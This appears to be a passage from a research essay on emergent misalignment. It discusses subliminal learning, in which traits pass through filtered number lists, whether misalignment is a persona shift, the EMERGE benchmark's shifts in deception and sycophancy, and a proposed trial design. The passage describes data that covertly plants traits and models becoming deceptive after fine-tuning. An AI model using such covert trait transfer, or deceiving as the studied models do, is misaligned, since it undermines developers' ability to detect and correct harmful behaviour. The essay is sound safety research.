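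The outcome also depends on the model and the amount of training. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. In most cases, stopping training early avoided the misalignment and kept over 90% of the performance on the training task. Any forecast based only on the data would be the same for a model that stopped early and one that kept training, so it would be wrong about one of them when their outcomes differ.

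### Traits in lists of numbers

In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025, a model picks up a trait from data that seem unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the usual procedure. A teacher model is told that it loves cats and then asked to continue a sequence such as 378, 232, 489, 550. A filter removes every reply that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators. A student model, which starts as a copy of the teacher without the instruction about cats, trains on 10,000 of the remaining replies. When asked for its favourite animal, the student then says "cat" more often than it did before training.

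Biber's markers are useless here because a list of numbers has no verbs, pronouns or hedges. Lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats are in the same register as lists from one without it. If harmful traits pass through data in this way, no measure of register will help identify the data before training.

But other counts may work. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) replaced every number in the teacher's lists with a random draw from the numbers the teacher tends to write first. This destroyed the order of the numbers and any link with the prompt. In small models with 160 million parameters, the new lists still passed on between 40 and 92% of the trait, after subtracting the effect of control data. Much of the signal was therefore in how often each number appeared, which anyone can count. But a surplus of some number is hard to interpret, because it has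 no conventional link with cats as contractions have with conversation.

That link may also be specific to one model. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the student trained only on its own text, and a judge model with a hidden preference supplied the scores. The student still acquired the preference. When the researchers built a judge with the same preference on another model, it favoured different strings, and they detected no transfer. This setup also has no fixed dataset to measure before training.

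Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) explains it as the student learning a direction that acts like the teacher's instruction. The paper on LoRA attributes the effect to that method, a form of fine-tuning that trains only small added matrices. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) notes that other researchers have also found the effect only with LoRA but consider LoRA part of the mechanism. It adds that attempts to pass traits between different models mostly failed when the training data was numbers, but ordinary language has worked in at least one study. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) calls the effect brittle and also finds that data carrying one trait can pass on related ones.

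For most developers, subliminal learning is probably a smaller danger than plainly bad advice in the training data. It matters most when the teacher and student models are closely related, as when a company trains a new model on the output of an older version.

### Is emergent misalignment a change of persona?

If fine-tuning doesn't change a model's persona, a forecast based on personas and their registers predicts the wrong thing. Li and colleagues argue that fine-tuning doesn't change the persona, or at least that emergent misalignment is not a general switch to an evil character. They compared models trained on insecure code with the original models, which were either instructed to be evil or given eight examples of evil answers. For each of the three conditions, they correlated the evil score of the answers to 2,000 prompts with the prompts' distance from the insecure code.

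| | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Olmo-3.1-32B | Gemma-3-27B | Average | Average evil score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on insecure code | −0.86 | −0.64 | −0.65 | −0.84 | −0.75 | 28 |
| Told to be evil | −0.08 | −0.28 | −0.66 | +0.69 | −0.08 | 50 |
| Eight evil examples | +0.23 | −0.01 | +0.77 | +0.72 | +0.43 | 17 |

Harm decreases with distance from the training data only in the fine-tuned models. Li and colleagues conclude that the harm generalizes from the training data, and that describing the model as having an evil persona humanises it without explaining much.

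The averages make the comparison look more decisive than it is. In Olmo, the instruction to be evil produced the same correlation as the fine-tuning. The average of −0.08 comes from four very different values, two of which are large and have opposite signs.

The distance is also a poor test of the prompted models. It measures how far a prompt lies from the insecure code, but the model that was told to be evil was never trained on that code, so there is no reason its behaviour should depend on this distance. For the eight examples, a better comparison would measure the distance from those examples.

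A third reply is that a persona needn't be equally strong everywhere. In the mixture account, the probability of a character depends on the text so far, p(z | c). Training on insecure code should therefore raise the probability of a malicious author most in contexts that resemble the training data. An instruction to be evil is part of every context, so it should affect responses to all prompts. On this reading, the mixture account predicts roughly what Li and colleagues found.

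However, this reply makes the theory hard to test, because if a persona can be strong in one context and weak in the next, the theory fits almost any pattern of behaviour. Its supporters would have to predict in advance which contexts the persona will appear in. Register might let them do this, but it would have to predict better than Li and colleagues' distance does.

### Which behaviours to forecast

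Most of these forecasts aim at a single misalignment rate, but the benchmark of Domingues and colleagues, called EMERGE, shows how much that rate leaves out. It has 3,202 test items for eight behaviours: abuse, hostility to humanity, help with weapons of mass destruction, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination and sycophancy. Items from the same field as the training data don't count. If r is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards, the shift is

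Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

or the share of the remaining room that the model has used up. A model that deceives in 60% of cases and then in 80% has a shift of 0.5. A rise from 5% to 25% is also 20 points but gives only 0.21.

Across 104 combinations of model and bad dataset, scores on the usual eight questions correlated well with the overall size of the change (rank correlation 0.84), but they were a poor guide to which behaviours had changed. Models trained on insecure code averaged zero on the questions, although the training shifted discrimination by 0.18. Models trained on wrong mathematics also averaged zero, despite a shift of 0.31 in deception.

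Any forecast should start with deception. It rose in every model, it had the largest shift in nine of the thirteen datasets, and the usual questions explained only 28% of its variance. Register seems a weak guide to it, because a lie and an honest answer can use the same grammar. Sycophancy and abuse may be easier to predict, because both are stances toward the listener and a program can count words of praise and insult, although Biber's list would need extra markers for them. Register has little to explain in help with weapons of mass destruction, which shifted least in EMERGE and depends on what the model has learned and whether it refuses.

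### A fair trial

The quickest test would be to add the register distance to Chen and colleagues' formula, since their data and code are public, but a success would be hard to interpret. Each of their ten single-failure datasets comes from a different field, such as sycophancy in business or hallucination in medicine. GPT-4o drafted the answers in these datasets and GPT-5.4 drafted the harmless controls, so counts of linguistic markers might separate the two groups because different models wrote them.

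A fair test would vary content and register independently. It could use three kinds of advice (correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong) in three fields and four registers, such as chat replies, forum posts, textbook passages and newspaper columns, for a total of 36 datasets. One model should write all the versions at equal length, and people should check samples to make sure the rewriting didn't change the recommendation. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) shows that such rewriting is practical. For a different purpose, it kept 18,447 requests for advice unchanged and rewrote the answers in German, capital letters, Shakespearean English and verse. These are styles or languages more than registers, but the procedure would be the same.

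Three open models and two training runs per dataset would require 216 runs, about twice as many as Domingues and colleagues needed for their bad datasets. The models should be ones that can become misaligned. In EMERGE, Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed after training on any of the thirteen datasets, so a study of that model would have little to forecast.

The register distance should compete with simpler and stronger predictors, all fixed before the first training run.

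| Predictor | Reason to include it |
|---|---|
| Average length of the answers | length differs between registers and has misled researchers before |
| Average of −log₂ q per token in the original model | text that a model finds unfamiliar may disturb it whatever the register |
| Field of the advice | shows what topic alone can forecast |
| Register distance R | the proposal |
| R with counts of stance markers | the reply to the problem of matched datasets |
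| Projection onto a persona vector | includes the content of the answers, but needs access to activations |
| A language model's rating of the data | the best published method |

The trial should test the forecasts on fields, registers and models that were not used to fit them, and keep the correct and wrong versions of the same answers on the same side of that split. Besides the AUROC and the squared error, it should report how often a predictor gives the wrong version of a pair a higher risk than the correct one. Guessing gets this right half the time, and R alone will probably do little better. A more useful test is whether adding R to the language model's rating reduces its error.

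The number of datasets limits what such a trial can show, however many answers each dataset contains. With 36 datasets, a correlation must exceed about 0.33 to pass the usual 5% significance test, so the trial would miss weak effects of register.

Zhang and colleagues found that models usually became more misaligned the better they fitted the bad data. If a model learns verse more slowly than chat, verse will therefore look safer after the same number of training steps. Researchers should also compare the models at the point where they give equally bad advice on new questions from the field they were trained on.

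Every trained model should answer test questions in all four registers. If the models trained on bad forum posts misbehave mainly in forum posts, register predicts where the harm appears, even if R does not separate good data from bad. A developer who fine-tunes a model on customer emails could then test it with requests for emails as well as the usual questions about ruling the world.
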